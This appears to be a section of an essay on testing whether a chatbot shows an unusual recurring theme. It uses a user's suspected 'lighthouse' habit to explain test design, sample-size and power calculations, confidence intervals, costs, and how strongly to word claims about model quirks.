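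1. Write down the theme and its definition first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they are measuring precisely and in advance, including what they leave out. Joan might count the word "lighthouse" and any unmistakable description of one, but not lamps, beacons or the sea. She should also decide how many conversations to run and which models to compare, then post the plan somewhere that records the date. Her original sixty conversations suggested the theme, so they can't count as evidence in the test.

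2. Start every conversation afresh, with memory, custom instructions and search turned off. Joan should note the model's exact version and the date, and leave the temperature at its usual setting. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, warns against adjusting it to get steadier results. A lower temperature would change the habit she is trying to measure.

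3. Fix a varied set of prompts that don't suggest the theme. These could include emails, recipes, stories and questions about tax, but nothing about coasts or guiding lights. Ideally, someone who doesn't know what Joan is looking for would choose them.

4. Give the same prompts to comparison models, under the same conditions.

5. Label the answers blind. Joan should remove the models' names, shuffle all the answers together and only then decide which contain a lighthouse. A friend who doesn't know her theory would be a better judge.

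6. Report every run, with intervals. This includes refusals, failures and any model that spoiled the pattern. She should publish the prompts and answers too, since nothing in them is private.

A program can search for a single word, but identifying a looser theme such as "loneliness" requires judgement. If Joan uses a judge model, she should adjust its instructions on one set of answers and check it on another. Arawjo recommends having people label at least 30 randomly chosen answers from each model for the correction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that automation can push evaluators towards whatever is easy for a machine to score. Joan could easily end up counting the word "lonely" instead of measuring the mood she had noticed.

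The varied prompts in step 3 matter because repeated answers to the same prompt may not be independent. Suppose Joan used only ten prompts and ran each 28 times. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be 3.7, and her 280 answers would carry as much information as about 76 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in models' answers, cites the term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for treating such repeats as independent. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, allowing for repeats can make the margin of error more than three times as wide.

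Repeated prompts also make intervals harder to calculate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) compared several methods on groups of related questions. Only one, which modelled the groups explicitly, was reliable at every sample size. The simplest solution is to use each prompt once per model. Even then, the result applies only to requests like the ones in the set.

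### How many conversations it takes

The number of conversations Joan needs depends on how rare the theme is and how large a difference she wants to detect. Suppose her assistant really mentions lighthouses in 5% of conversations and the comparison model in 1%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% *power*) at the conventional 5% significance threshold.

If she runs *n* conversations with each model, the uncertainty in the difference between the two shares is about

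√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

To count as significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times this uncertainty. Chance will make the observed difference smaller than the true one about half the time, so the true difference has to be larger still. For 80% power, it must be a further 0.84 times the uncertainty, or 2.80 times in all. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.80² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

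With rates of 5% and 1%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0099) / 0.0016, or about 280 conversations per model. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small counts, would need about 330. The same formula gives very different answers for other rates:

| True rates | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 17 |
| 5% and 1% | 280 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 0.1% | 2,900 |

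One person can therefore confirm a glaring habit in an afternoon, but measuring a rare one takes automation or a laboratory.

In a typical result for 280 conversations each, Joan would find lighthouses in 14 from her assistant and 3 from the other model. The Wilson intervals are 3.0% to 8.2% and 0.4% to 3.1%. These overlap slightly, but Arawjo points out that checking for overlap doesn't settle whether two rates differ, and recommends an interval for the difference itself. Combining the two Wilson intervals in a standard way gives a difference of 3.9 percentage points, with a range of about 1.1 to 7.2. Since the range excludes zero, Joan has good evidence that her assistant mentions lighthouses more often. Finding no clear difference would have been weaker evidence that the rates are equal, because a test with 80% power misses a real difference of this size one time in five.

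Comparing more models creates more chances of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Without any correction, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons reduced this to about 4%. If Joan compares her assistant with three other models, the same correction raises the number of conversations she needs from 280 to about 375 per model.

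The cost is modest for short answers. Providers charge by the token, and prices differ between models and change often, so Joan would need to substitute current prices in this example. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. Then 280 conversations with 100-token prompts and 800-token answers cost about $6. If the model also writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the provider charges for them, the total is about $27.

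Long conversations cost much more because the model has to process all the earlier messages again before writing each new one. At the same prices, 280 self-interactions of thirty 300-token messages each would cost about $245, though many providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

Joan may find the time harder to spare than the money for tokens, since reading 560 answers at one a minute takes over nine hours. She could avoid the token charges by pasting the prompts into the ordinary app, but that would take even longer. If her claim is about the app, though, she should test it there, because the app adds its own system prompt.

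### The least evidence for each claim

The test is designed mainly for claims that a theme is unusually common or peculiar to one model. Other claims need less evidence, or a different kind. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Least evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse turned up. | One complete transcript | "It mentioned a lighthouse when I asked for help with an email about a deadline." |
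| Lighthouses turn up again and again. | A count over separate conversations, including those without the theme | "Lighthouses came up in 5 of my 60 conversations, with memory on." |
| They turn up more often than they would have anyway. | New conversations and a suitable base rate for the same prompts, with intervals | "In 280 new conversations it mentioned lighthouses in 5%. People given the same prompts did so in 1%." |
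| They are peculiar to this model. | The same prompts given to several models, with a correction for the number of comparisons | "It mentioned lighthouses more often than any of the three other models I tested." |
| They have a known cause. | A comparison in which only the suspected cause changes | "Deleting the note about my son cut the share of stories with lighthouses from 30% to 2%." |
| They reveal a preference. | Repeated choices between the theme and comparable alternatives, in random order and with varied wording | "It chose the lighthouse story over a similar one in 140 of 200 pairs." |

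A claim doesn't always need the evidence for the claims above it. For example, xAI could identify the cause of Grok's replies without comparing Grok with other chatbots, and a model could prefer a theme it rarely has the chance to mention.

A claim about what caused a theme should be no stronger than the test supports. If someone has found a likely source in the training data but nobody has retrained the model without it, they should call it "the most likely source" rather than "the cause". By the same standard, OpenAI can say that the Nerdy reward probably made goblins more common, but not by how much.

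The last row concerns what a model chooses, not what it feels, so none of the evidence in the table justifies words like "loves", "longs for" or "is obsessed with".

These rules apply to laboratories too. Anthropic could have used the heading "Mentions of particular philosophers" and reported the number of conversations about philosophy and the number in which Fisher came up. If nobody had kept count, a sentence such as "We did not record how often this happened or compare it with other models" would have been enough. NIST, the American standards agency, gives similar advice in its draft guidance on automated tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to report their uncertainty and make "qualified claims".

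### Would such rules silence early reports?

Someone could fairly object that if every user had to run 280 conversations before reporting a pattern, nobody would have posted about spiritual bliss in March 2024, and the researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins might also have kept quiet. People usually notice a pattern before they can measure it, and many lack the time and skill to measure it at all.

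But the test is necessary only for drawing a conclusion. To report seeing the theme, a user needs only the complete transcript, the date, the name of the model, whether memory was on, and a rough count of the conversations in which the theme didn't appear. Even *Lessons from a Chimp*, which strongly criticizes the use of anecdotes, accepts that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful.

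Some writers already separate impressions from measurements. *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026) introduces its subject as a "weird trend I perceive" in how assistants behave. The wording clearly marks this as an impression, and readers can look for the same trend. *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes a method for finding such states, links to the code and includes a request for criticism.

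No rule for writers can stop other people from turning a careful report into a conclusion, as happened with Fisher. Writers can make this less likely by putting the limits in the same sentence as the observation. "Fisher came up in 4 of about 300 conversations" is harder to quote misleadingly than "a fondness for particular philosophers" with a warning 14 pages earlier.

A report can also be a good reason to act before it is strong enough to support a conclusion. Lopez's collection can't show how many people developed spiral personas, but some of the people she describes seem to have lost touch with reality. That is reason enough for a company to search its own conversations, since the effort would be small compared with the harm it might prevent. If the company then published the number of conversations it searched, the definition it used, and the rate it found, outsiders would no longer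 have to guess the rate from forum posts.
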